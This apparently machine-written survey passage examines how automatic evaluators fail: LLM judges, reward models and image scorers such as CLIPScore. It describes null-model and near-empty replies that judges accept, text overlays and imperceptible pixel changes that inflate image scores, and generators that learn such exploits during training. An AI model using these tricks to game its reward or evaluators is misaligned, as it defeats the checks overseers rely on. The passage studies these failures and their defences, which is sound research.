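A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. Zheng and colleagues noted in 2024 that GPT-4-based judges often favoured the first. Soumik found almost no such bias in his five judges. When he gave them pairs of identical answers, each judge chose the two positions at rates within 4 percentage points of each other.

Identical answers are a weak test of position bias, however, because a judge can detect that they are identical and return a tie. Two different answers of equal quality would be a better test. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study of twelve judges and more than 100,000 evaluations in which position mattered most when the answers were close in quality. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* found that judges of images can be very sensitive to order, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that this sensitivity varies widely among judges of combined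 text and images.

The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and to record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on MT-Bench by 4.7 points. When Soumik also had the judges reason step by step and rate five criteria, the gains were 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were so small that they could be due to chance. Some of the improvement may come from the extra ties, which count as correct whenever people also called a tie.

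The order of the answers can also distort a test of judges. In the first version of *JudgeSense*, which Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew, the correct answer always came first, so a judge that always replied "A" looked perfect. The current version presents every pair in both orders.

### Preference for a judge's own answers

*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) summarises research from 2024 in which leading language models recognised and favoured their own outputs, and better recognition was associated with a stronger preference. In *UDA* (2025), judges' ratings of their own Arena-Hard answers ranged from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges' ratings of the same answers.

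Such figures are hard to interpret because a judge's own answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a "gold" judgment, a stand-in for the answer's actual quality, from the score the judge gives its own answer.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that got a hard question wrong will often fail to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one 30% of the time, and prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model 28% of the time. Only the difference of 2 percentage points is evidence of self-preference, and the other 28 reflect poor judging.

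In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges rate selections instead of written answers, so that writing style could not reveal the source. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding the source is therefore a simple precaution, but it may not be enough for ordinary text, where style can reveal the author. *UDA* describes large models that favour their own answers even when these are anonymous.

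Recent benchmarks have found little favouritism by judges towards models from their own family. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, had three judges grade the same 1,000 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, third with GPT-5.4 and fifth with Claude Opus 4.6.

*Legal Research Bench* also reports that judges were not lenient towards models from their own provider, on the grounds that each judge agreed with experts least on those models. But low agreement does not rule out leniency, because a judge can disagree with experts by being either too lenient or too harsh.

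### Rewording and repetition

Two researchers who want the same judgment may phrase their instructions differently. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how much this matters with 25 judges and 880 items. One pair of instructions asked whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate", with everything else about the task unchanged. Each judge also received the same wording twice, which showed how often its verdicts changed without any rewording. The cost of rewording is the additional loss of agreement:

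| Task | Possible verdicts | Agreement lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Check whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better response | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 points |

These averages exclude judges whose verdicts on a task changed too often even when the wording stayed the same. After the researchers accounted for similarities between models from the same company, only the first two losses were clearly above 2 points, the researchers' threshold for a meaningful effect.

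Coherence had the largest loss even after the researchers reduced its 1-to-5 scale, which offers more ways to disagree than a yes/no question, to two categories. Judges varied widely on this task. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its rating for 90.2% of summaries under the same wording and 84.0% under a new one, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 91.6% and 73.6%.

The interpretation assumes that the two wordings call for the same judgment. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked the structure of the instructions but had no independent person or model confirm that they were equivalent. Some of the loss could therefore come from reasonable responses to a slightly different question.

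Smaller studies disagree about how much a judge's verdicts depend on its prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a second, equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict on several of only ten questions. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), one judge kept 92% of its 300 verdicts when the prompt specified a different output format and asked for reasons first. Other judges agreed with it only 77% to 90% of the time, so the choice of judge mattered more than the change in prompt.

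Even an unchanged judge can give different verdicts on the same input. Developers often set the *temperature* to zero, which makes a model always pick the most probable next word and should make its output repeatable. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran judges ten times at this setting on one cloud platform. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 5% of verdicts flipped between runs on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5% to 10%.

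The flips occurred mostly in close comparisons, and with Gemini as the judge they largely averaged out. The top places among ten models stayed the same in every run. Replacing the judge had a larger effect. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one should beat the other, for example because it was a newer generation. With Gemini as the judge, 12 of these expectations held in every run, but only 8 held with every judge used to test them.

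### High scores without an answer

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model could score well without answering the prompts. They built "null models", which return the same text whatever the prompt, and submitted them to the three benchmarks with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They developed the text without using the benchmarks' prompts.

| Benchmark | Best null model | Best verified model at the time |
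|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, rating | 9.55 | 8.96 |

AlpacaEval's length correction raised the null model's win rate above the uncorrected 76.9% because the model's text was short. Correcting a benchmark for one known bias does not protect it against other attacks.

Zheng and colleagues tried two defences, and neither worked reliably. The first was to keep the judge's exact instructions secret and publish only reworded versions. A text developed on the reworded versions still had a win rate of 92.1% under the real instructions, with a small Llama 3 model as the judge. The second was a filter for improbable sequences of words, which did not consistently catch the texts. These judges are now old, and the experiment doesn't show that the same texts would work on current ones.

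The second demonstration, in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), followed an accidental discovery made while training a language model with rewards from a judge. The judge received a question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and labelled the reply correct or incorrect. During training, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and no longer contained any solution, but the judge kept labelling them correct.

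The researchers then tested ten near-empty replies on a range of judges. On questions from many school and university subjects, the judges wrongly accepted them at these rates:

| Judge | Average of ten replies | Most successful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Zhao and colleagues describe the weakness as widespread even among leading models, but in these results the strongest judges were far less susceptible than the open ones. Even a low failure rate can matter in training, because a generator that finds one empty reply the judge accepts can give that reply to every question.

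To address this, they trained two judges on examples of the failure. They took 20,000 questions, had a language model write solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually announces a solution without giving any of it. They labelled these sentences as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. On the questions in the table, both judges accepted each empty reply at most 0.2% of the time. On another set of questions, the larger judge still accepted one of the replies 5.1% of the time.

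The training did not make the judges reject too many answers. The smaller judge agreed with people on ordinary answers with a kappa of 0.90. For developers who cannot retrain a judge, showing it only the reply and the correct answer, without the question, helped substantially. Having the judge reason first or taking the majority of several verdicts did not reliably help.

### Testing reward models with RewardBench 2

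The first *RewardBench* (2024) tested whether a reward model scored a good answer above a bad one for the same prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder because, for most of its 1,865 prompts, the model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of these prompts. A model with an independent 80% chance of scoring the correct answer above each wrong one would succeed on only 51%.

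About 70% of the prompts come from unpublished conversations with real users, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them. The table compares the top reward model, a small model based on Llama 3.1 8B, against Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge.

| Area | Fault in the wrong answers | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | Breaking a rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
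| Mathematics | Wrong results | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | Complying with a request that a model should refuse | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | Straying from the question | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | Wrong answers among several right ones | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The "ties" prompts have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct color above every wrong answer, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. If it scored "red" far above the other correct colors, training could teach a generator to say "red" every time.

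The labels are weak in the benchmark's largest fact-based categories. For factuality, two language models labelled which answers were accurate, and Malik and colleagues checked only a sample by hand. If both models make the same factual error, the benchmark may penalise a reward model for giving the correct answer a higher score.

A reward model's score on *RewardBench 2* predicts well how it will perform in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers per prompt on seven other benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The correlation between the models' *RewardBench 2* scores and the quality of their choices was 0.87. However, the models ranged from weak to strong, and the correlation among the few best could be much lower.

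A reward model's score on *RewardBench 2* is a much weaker guide to how well it will work in training. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The worst reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good language models. Some with top scores gave worse results because their developers had built them from a different base model than the one in training, or had trained them on different kinds of prompts. The researchers advise copying the method behind a successful reward model instead of using the model itself.

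Earlier tests had the same limitation. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the first *RewardBench* were associated with worse results when those models were used to train language models. One possible reason is that a benchmark uses a fixed set of answers, while training keeps changing the language model's answers and reinforces any that the reward model overrates.

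Small changes to the text can also expose errors that a standard benchmark misses. In *reWordBench* (2025), every top reward model from the first *RewardBench* was brittle when the researchers changed the inputs without changing their meaning or the correct ranking. Regularisation during training, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, made the scores more consistent.

### Answers that a program can check

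For some tasks, an ordinary program can replace the learned scorer. It can compare a mathematical result with the known solution, or run *unit tests*, which give code some inputs and check its outputs. The answer's length and tone don't affect the score. A few lines of code can determine with certainty whether an answer contains the letter u, yet the top reward model chose the right answer on only 66.3% of the *RewardBench 2* prompts that set rules of this kind.

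These checks can also be wrong. A program has to find the final answer in the text and recognise it in different forms, and a simple program might reject "1/2" because it expects "0.5". Malik and colleagues verified every mathematics item by hand because automatic answer extraction was so unreliable. Developers sometimes use a judge instead of such rigid rules, but the judge may reward empty replies. Unit tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, so a sorting function that deletes duplicates will pass if none of the test lists contains any.

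Few requirements for images allow an exact check. A program can measure an image's width or confirm that it is black and white, but it needs a neural network to tell whether the image shows three dogs. An object detector with a fixed counting rule is still inexact, and the one in Bhatnagar's study rejected many correct images. Qualities such as beauty or realism have no known right answer to compare with.

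## Raising a score by altering the image without improving it

Image scorers can fail much as some language-model judges did when they accepted near-empty replies. Writing the prompt across a picture, or changing its pixels by amounts too small to see, can raise its score without making it match the prompt any better.

### Why written words raise the score

A *text overlay* is writing placed in an image that raises its score without changing the scene shown. It works on CLIP because pictures on the web often contain words that their captions repeat, such as the title on a book cover or the name over a shop. CLIP is trained to match each image to its caption among thousands, and these words make the match easier because few other captions in the batch contain them. Training therefore pushes the image encoder to record written words in the same vector as objects. As a result, the word "cat"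 written in an image can raise its cosine similarity with a prompt that asks for a cat.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, investigated where CLIP models process writing in an image. They wrote wrong labels on photographs from 100 categories, then trained linear classifiers to identify the written label from the encoder's summary vector at each layer. At the final layer, the classifiers were over 99% accurate for every model tested. Information about objects built up gradually across the layers, but information about the writing appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. A small group of attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the image, carries much of the information about the writing. When the researchers made these heads attend less to the picture, the written label had less influence on the model's prediction.

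A scorer has to read text to judge an image for a prompt that asks for a shop sign reading "Bakery". But the same word also raises the score when the prompt asks for a bakery and the image shows a blank wall with "bakery" written on it.

### Scrambling the words in scientific figures

Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues (2025), in *TikZero*, measured how much of a CLIPScore comes from text. They studied generators that turn a caption into a program for drawing a scientific figure, and suspected that some scored well because they copied words from the caption into the figure. To test this, they applied ROT13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, to all visible text. "Dog" becomes "qbt", while the shapes and the layout stay the same. Then they computed CLIPScore again, here multiplied by 100:

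| Generator | Original text | Scrambled text | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 13.3 | 41.9% |
| TikZero+ | 24.2 | 11.5 | 47.5% |
| AutomaTikZ v2 | 15.8 | 8.0 | 50.8% |
| TikZero | 10.1 | 7.2 | 71.9% |

AutomaTikZ v2 led TikZero by 5.7 points before the scrambling and by 0.8 points after it, so most of its lead came from text.

The original human-made figures for these captions also kept only 50.8% of their score under ROT13. A good scientific figure labels its axes and parts, and the caption usually mentions the same names, so losing about half the score is normal for this kind of image. ROT13 also turns correct labels into nonsense, which makes the figure worse for a human reader too. The drop therefore measures the text's whole influence on the score, including the credit that correct labels deserve.

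After the scrambling, GPT-4o's figures kept less of their score than the human-made ones did, and Belouadi and colleagues suggest that the model may copy captions too much. But copying doesn't explain its first place, because it still had the highest score after the scrambling, and human raters also judged its figures the best match for the captions. The raters also put AutomaTikZ v2 slightly ahead of TikZero, though by a smaller margin than CLIPScore did.

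### Eight manipulations and eight judges

General vision-language models can also overrate an image because of writing on it. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eight such models as judges on 500 instruction-image pairs, 100 each of people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. To get images of varied accuracy, they often changed the instruction before giving it to the generator, DALL-E 3. For example, the image paired with "three flamingos in a meadow" might come from a request for four flamingos in a rainforest. Human raters gave the images an average of 2.57 on a scale from 1 to 5.

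The judges rated the images from 0 to 5, before and after eight kinds of manipulation. The table shows the lowest and highest change in the average score for any judge and kind of image:

| Manipulation | Lowest change | Highest change |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the whole instruction on the image | +3.0% | +109.6% |
| Drawing boxes around the main objects | −8.0% | +80.2% |
| Writing "Reference Image" | −7.6% | +36.6% |
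| Writing one keyword, such as "Cat" | −1.2% | +29.9% |
| Adding a black border | −6.1% | +20.9% |
| Changing the brightness | −2.2% | +15.8% |
| Changing the mid-tones (gamma correction) | −0.9% | +15.4% |
| Beautifying faces (people only) | −8.3% | +3.8% |

Only the written instruction raised the average for every judge and every kind of image. The other manipulations raised some judges' scores and lowered others'. Boxes raised GPT-4o's average for indoor scenes by 80% but slightly lowered Qwen2.5-VL's. "Reference Image" raised LLaVA-1.5's scores but lowered GPT-4o's average in all five categories. Beautifying faces raised the scores of four judges and lowered those of the other four, which is weak evidence of a general preference for beautified faces.

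The percentages need some care because several judges started from very low scores. Writing the instruction on indoor scenes raised GPT-4o's average by 44%, or half a point out of five. For LLaVA-1.5's ratings of animals, the rise was 110%, or 0.91 points. The effect of the written instruction in points was:

| Judge | Animals | Indoor scenes | Average gain, all five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.17 → 1.24 | 1.78 → 1.89 | 0.10 |
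| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.02 → 1.07 | 1.38 → 1.53 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 → 0.72 | 1.14 → 1.64 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.76 → 1.94 | 2.69 → 3.06 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.12 → 2.24 | 2.95 → 3.17 | 0.21 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.83 → 1.74 | 1.11 → 2.30 | 0.82 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 2.81 → 3.74 | 3.19 → 3.73 | 0.64 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.17 → 4.56 | 4.51 → 4.73 | 0.82 |

The three LLaVA models were much easier to mislead than the others. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the gain was around a tenth of a point.

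Some of the smaller effects may not be real. For each judge and kind of image, Hwang and colleagues tried 16 brightness settings, seven border widths and five text positions, and reported whichever raised the score most. If none of the 16 brightness settings had any effect and their random errors were independent, the largest measured effect would still be about 1.8 standard errors above zero on average. This could explain many gains of 1% or 2%, but hardly a doubling. The judges' instructions also mentioned image quality, so a higher score for a brighter picture is not necessarily a mistake.

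The researchers also tried two changes to the judge's prompt, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Averaged over four kinds of image, the instruction written in the image raised scores by 5.8% under the normal prompt, 5.3% under a prompt to ignore superficial changes, and 6.0% under a prompt to reason step by step. Neither change removed the effect, but the warning about superficial changes didn't mention text. A more specific warning, such as "ignore any writing that is not part of the scene", might work better.

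Comparing two images instead of rating one didn't help either. The researchers generated a second set of images and had GPT-4.1-mini choose between the two sets, showing it every pair in both orders. In four of the five categories, the first set won no more often than the second. After the researchers wrote the instruction on the first set's images, that set won more often in all four.

These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to how large the effect is on current ones. The weakness was still present in 2026 in at least one related task. In *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026), written labels and instructions misled vision-language models about whether an image was AI-generated more often than random text did.

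### How tiny changes add up

An image can also get a higher score with no visible change. Let $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ be the brightness values in the image, three for each pixel, and let $s(x)$ be its score. The gradient $g_i$ is the rate at which the score changes when $x_i$ changes. If each value changes by a small amount $\delta_i$, then approximately

$$s(x+\delta) \approx s(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\delta_i.$$

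Suppose no value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The best strategy is to add $\varepsilon$ wherever $g_i$ is positive and subtract it wherever $g_i$ is negative. Every term in the sum is then positive or zero, and the score rises by about

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |g_i|.$$

The sum is large because $n$ is large. A CLIP input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If changing one value by a single level out of 255 changes the cosine by one millionth, changing all of them in the right direction raises it by about 0.15. That would raise a poor match from 0.20 to 0.35, above most genuine matches.

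When the directions are random, most of the small effects cancel, and the score in this example typically changes by only about 0.0004. A scorer can therefore be stable under random noise but easy to manipulate with chosen changes of the same size. The approximation holds only for small changes, because the gradient changes as the image does.

### High CLIP scores for the wrong pictures

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *FuseDream* when they used CLIP to steer an image generator. They adjusted a photograph's pixels using the strategy above and got a nearly identical picture with a much higher score. They also started from a generated picture of a dog and searched for generator inputs that would raise the CLIP score for "a photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture still showed a dog, with slightly different colours.

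To fix this, they scored many randomly shifted, resized, recoloured and partly covered copies of each picture and averaged the scores. A change that raises the score of one exact arrangement of pixels seldom works on all these copies. With the averaged score as its target, the search turned the dog into a white cat. These were individual examples from 2021, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

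In Ganz and Elad (2024), *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, the numbers are averages over a benchmark of image edits. The researchers compared ordinary CLIP with CLIP-JEM, a version whose image encoder they had trained further on manipulated and artificial images. They then changed the pixels by at most 2 levels out of 255, lowering the scores of well-edited images and raising those of unedited images and random noise. The average cosines were:

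| Image | CLIP, before | CLIP, after | CLIP-JEM, before | CLIP-JEM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well edited | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Unedited | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Random noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

After the changes, ordinary CLIP scored random noise about as high as it had originally scored the good edits. CLIP-JEM kept the three kinds of image in the right order, but its gap between edited and unedited images shrank from 0.021 to 0.009, so it may sometimes have scored an individual unedited image above an edited one.

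CLIP-JEM was also more sensitive to visible damage. When Ganz and Elad blended good images with noise, ordinary CLIP gave higher scores to the noisier versions until noise made up about 45% of the blend, while CLIP-JEM's scores fell as the noise increased. These tests measure resistance to manipulation and noise, not whether CLIP-JEM agrees with human raters better than CLIP does on ordinary images.

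One altered picture can also score highly for several prompts at once. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025, *FoCLIP*) altered a picture of sunflowers to score highly for ten prompts naming famous artworks. They report that CLIPScore rose by an average of 42.7% for the artworks, and by 27.3% in tests with 25 to 100 categories of everyday objects and animals. The altered pictures stayed fairly clear but didn't show what the prompts described.

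Chen and colleagues also found that removing the colour lowered the scores of altered images by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the originals. They built a detector that flags an image if its score falls too far in greyscale, and report a success rate of 91%.

That figure is hard to interpret because the paper calls it both "accuracy" and "precision". Accuracy is the share of all images that the detector classifies correctly, while precision is the share of flagged images that are altered. The researchers adjusted the detector's thresholds on the test images, so the figure is probably too high, and they acknowledge that it may not hold for other ways of altering images.

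The detector would be even less useful if manipulation were rare. Suppose one image in a hundred is altered, and the detector catches 91% of those but also flags 9% of the unaltered ones. Only about 9% of the flagged images would be altered. Unaltered images for prompts that depend on colour, such as "a red dog", could be flagged especially often, because removing the colour removes part of what the prompt describes.

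### Adding one to every pixel value

Scores can also shift when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Zhang and Wan took images that Stable Diffusion 3 had generated for 1,000 everyday captions and added 1 to every brightness value below the maximum of 255. The images looked the same as before. The table shows how far the scores moved in either direction, on a scale where VQAScore and DSG run from 0 to 100 and CLIPScore is 100 times the cosine:

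| Scorer | Average shift | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.44 | 10.36 |
| CLIPScore | 0.74 | 7.30 |
| DSG | 3.09 | 50.00 |

VQAScore changed most on an image for the prompt "a sculpture of a green hot rod on a city sidewalk". The original scored 43.85 and the altered copy scored 33.49, although the two look identical.

DSG scores change in jumps. If a prompt has four questions and one answer flips, the score changes by 25 points, or by more if other questions depend on that answer. A trivial change to an image can therefore add or remove half of its score when the vision-language model's answer is borderline.

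The average shifts look similar for VQAScore and CLIPScore, but they matter more for CLIPScore because, in the same study, the four generators' average CLIPScores differed by less than one point, while their VQAScores ranged from about 76 to 91. So a typical CLIPScore shift on a single image is as large as the difference between a 2022 generator and one from 2024. Adding 1 to every pixel value still may not reorder the generators, because shifts on individual images can cancel in an average.

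In best-of-N, a shift of this size can change which image wins if the two best candidates differ by half a point. Rescoring each candidate after a harmless change gives a rough estimate of the smallest difference worth acting on.

### Access to the scorer

Anyone might brighten an image uniformly by accident, for example by saving it in different software. We can infer little from the effect of that change about how far the worst deliberate change could move a score. The pixel changes in *FuseDream*, CLIP-JEM and *FoCLIP* required the scorer's gradient, which is easy to compute for a public model such as CLIP. Someone who can only submit images to a commercial judge would have to estimate the gradient from many ratings, which is much slower.

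Text overlays need far less access to the scorer. Hwang and colleagues used only the judges' ratings to choose where to place the text. Someone who knows the prompt could write it on the image without seeing any ratings, though the score would probably rise less without a search for the best position. A generator trained with the scorer as its reward can also learn to add such text by itself.

It is less certain whether a manipulation designed for one scorer also works on a scorer its designer has never used. Writing the instruction on the image worked on all eight judges that Hwang and colleagues tested, which suggests that the basic method transfers widely. But they chose where to put the text separately for each judge, so the result doesn't cleanly test whether one altered image works on an unseen scorer.

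Pixel changes are probably less likely to raise the scores of other scorers, since they exploit the gradient of one particular model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, raising the plain CLIP score did not raise the averaged score by a similar amount, even though both used the same CLIP model. But scorers that share an image encoder may share its weaknesses, and many scorers build on CLIP.

Zhang and Wan showed that harmless changes can move VQAScore, but none of the studies discussed here tried to raise it on purpose, with either text or pixel changes. There are reasons to expect that both would work. VQAScore is a probability computed from the image, so anyone with the model can calculate its gradient. LLaVA-1.5, which Lin and colleagues used for one version of VQAScore, was also among the judges most affected by written instructions. But those judges gave ratings from 0 to 5, while VQAScore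 is based on a yes-or-no question, so their results don't show how large the effect on VQAScore would be.

### What protection costs

Hufe and colleagues defended CLIP against misleading text in images by switching off the attention heads that pass written words to the summary vector, which requires no retraining. In the ViT-L model, accuracy on photographs with a wrong label written on them rose from 51.9% to 72.2%. This was still below the 79.5% accuracy on the same kind of photographs without labels, which had fallen by only 0.2 points. The loss was larger on other tasks, including 1.7 points on recognising types of aircraft.

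The new method did better than an earlier defence, which adds a learned word to CLIP's text input, on two of three sets of real photographs with misleading writing. On the third, the new method reached 60.6% and the earlier one 82.8%.

These tests measure object recognition, which suffers little when a model ignores text. But a scorer also has to judge whether a poster shows the right title or a diagram has the right labels, and a CLIP model that can hardly read would be a poor choice for that. In the ROT13 test, the human-made figures lost half their score when their text became unreadable, which suggests how much legitimate evidence such a defence could remove.

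The defence may also do little for VQA-style scorers and judges. It only keeps information about written words out of the summary vector that CLIPScore uses, and Hufe and colleagues note that this information can still reach models such as LLaVA through the vectors for individual image patches.

Another option is to remove any writing from the image, score it again, and compare the two scores. A large drop would identify images whose scores depend on text. Like ROT13, this would also penalise text that belongs in the picture, so the check suits prompts that don't call for writing. For other prompts, a large drop is better treated as a reason for a person to look at the image than as proof of cheating.

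One defence against pixel changes is to average an existing scorer's scores over many altered copies of each image, but using 50 copies takes about 50 times as much computation. Random recolouring or cropping can also hide details that the prompt asks for.

A robust encoder such as CLIP-JEM avoids this repeated work, but it has to be trained, and its scores are on a different scale. A cosine of 0.20 was a good result for CLIP-JEM but the level of random noise for ordinary CLIP, so old thresholds and published CLIPScores no longer apply. If a benchmark's images come straight from known generators, protection against deliberate pixel changes may not justify the effort of switching. Switching makes more sense when the people submitting images can compute the scorer's gradient and benefit from a higher score.

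## Choosing outputs and training generators by a score

A scorer's errors matter even when nobody is trying to exploit them, because best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning both favour images that the scorer overrates. Such images turn up more often as the number of candidates or training steps grows.

### How much of the winner's score is error

Suppose an image's score $s$ is its true quality $q$ plus an error $e$. The two are independent and normally distributed around 0, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$. If we know only an image's score, its expected quality is

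$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s.$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. Best-of-N uses nothing but the scores, so the formula also applies to the winner. Let $m_N$ be the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's expected score is then $m_N\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$, and its expected quality is

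$$\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{win}}] = m_N\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}} = m_N\, r\, \sigma_q,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between score and quality.

For 16 candidates, $m_N$ is about 1.77. If the standard deviations of quality and error are both 1, the winner's expected score is 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50. Its expected quality is 1.25, and the other 1.25 is error. Selecting with a perfect verifier would give an expected quality of 1.77. Best-of-16 therefore improves on a random image, whose expected quality is 0, but the score overstates the improvement by a factor of two.

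The correlation $r$ has to hold among images for the same prompt. Like AUROC, a correlation pooled across many prompts can be high even when the scorer chooses poorly within each prompt.

### Errors that cancel the gain

With normal errors, extra candidates never lower the expected quality, because very large errors are so rare that a very high score nearly always requires high quality as well. An error more than five standard deviations above zero turns up about once in 3.5 million images. The gain from extra candidates does slow down, because $m_N$ grows slowly.

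This changes when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common. A very high score is then most likely due to one huge error. Since the error is independent of quality, the winner's expected quality falls back towards that of a random image as $N$ grows.

Exploitable errors can do more damage, because the feature that raises the score may also make the image worse. Suppose one image in a hundred has the prompt written across it. Such an image always scores 10 but has a quality of −1, and all other images follow the normal model above. The table compares the winner's expected score and quality with and without these images:

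| Candidates | Score, normal errors | Quality, normal errors | Score, with exploit | Quality, with exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.79 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.61 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 6.49 | 0.40 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 9.54 | −0.77 |

With the exploit, quality peaks at around 16 candidates and then falls, while the score keeps rising. A fault that affects 1% of images would barely change the results of a test on random images, but a set of 256 candidates has a 92% chance of containing at least one affected image.

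### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

The researchers measured the amount of optimisation as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. The KL divergence is 0 when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. For best-of-N it is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, so $d$ is about 1.35 for 16 candidates. The change in the gold score closely followed

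$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

with different constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The best-of-N curve rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $\alpha/\beta$. The reinforcement learning curve also rises and then falls. The peak depends on the reward model, so the curves don't provide a safe number of candidates or training steps for other scorers.

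Ban, Hsu and colleagues reported a similar outcome with images in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026). They trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on a single preference scorer and compared its images with those of the untrained version. The reward kept rising, but quality as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash soon levelled off and then declined. With a scorer trained on votes from Arena, a site where users choose between generators' images, the trained version never won more than 50.7% of comparisons. With PickScore, it won less than 50% from the first check onwards.

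Both versions increasingly left out content specified in the prompts. Ban and colleagues attribute this to using one overall score, which lets better appearance make up for missing content.

### Searching with image verifiers

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used four verifiers to choose among images from FLUX.1-dev, an earlier generator. Three were existing scorers, and the fourth was an ensemble that chose the image with the best average rank across those three. The table shows the results of choosing from 96 images for each of 200 prompts. The last column shows Gemini 1.5 Flash's ratings of the chosen images, from 0 to 100, on five qualities, including accuracy and originality.

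| Verifier | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

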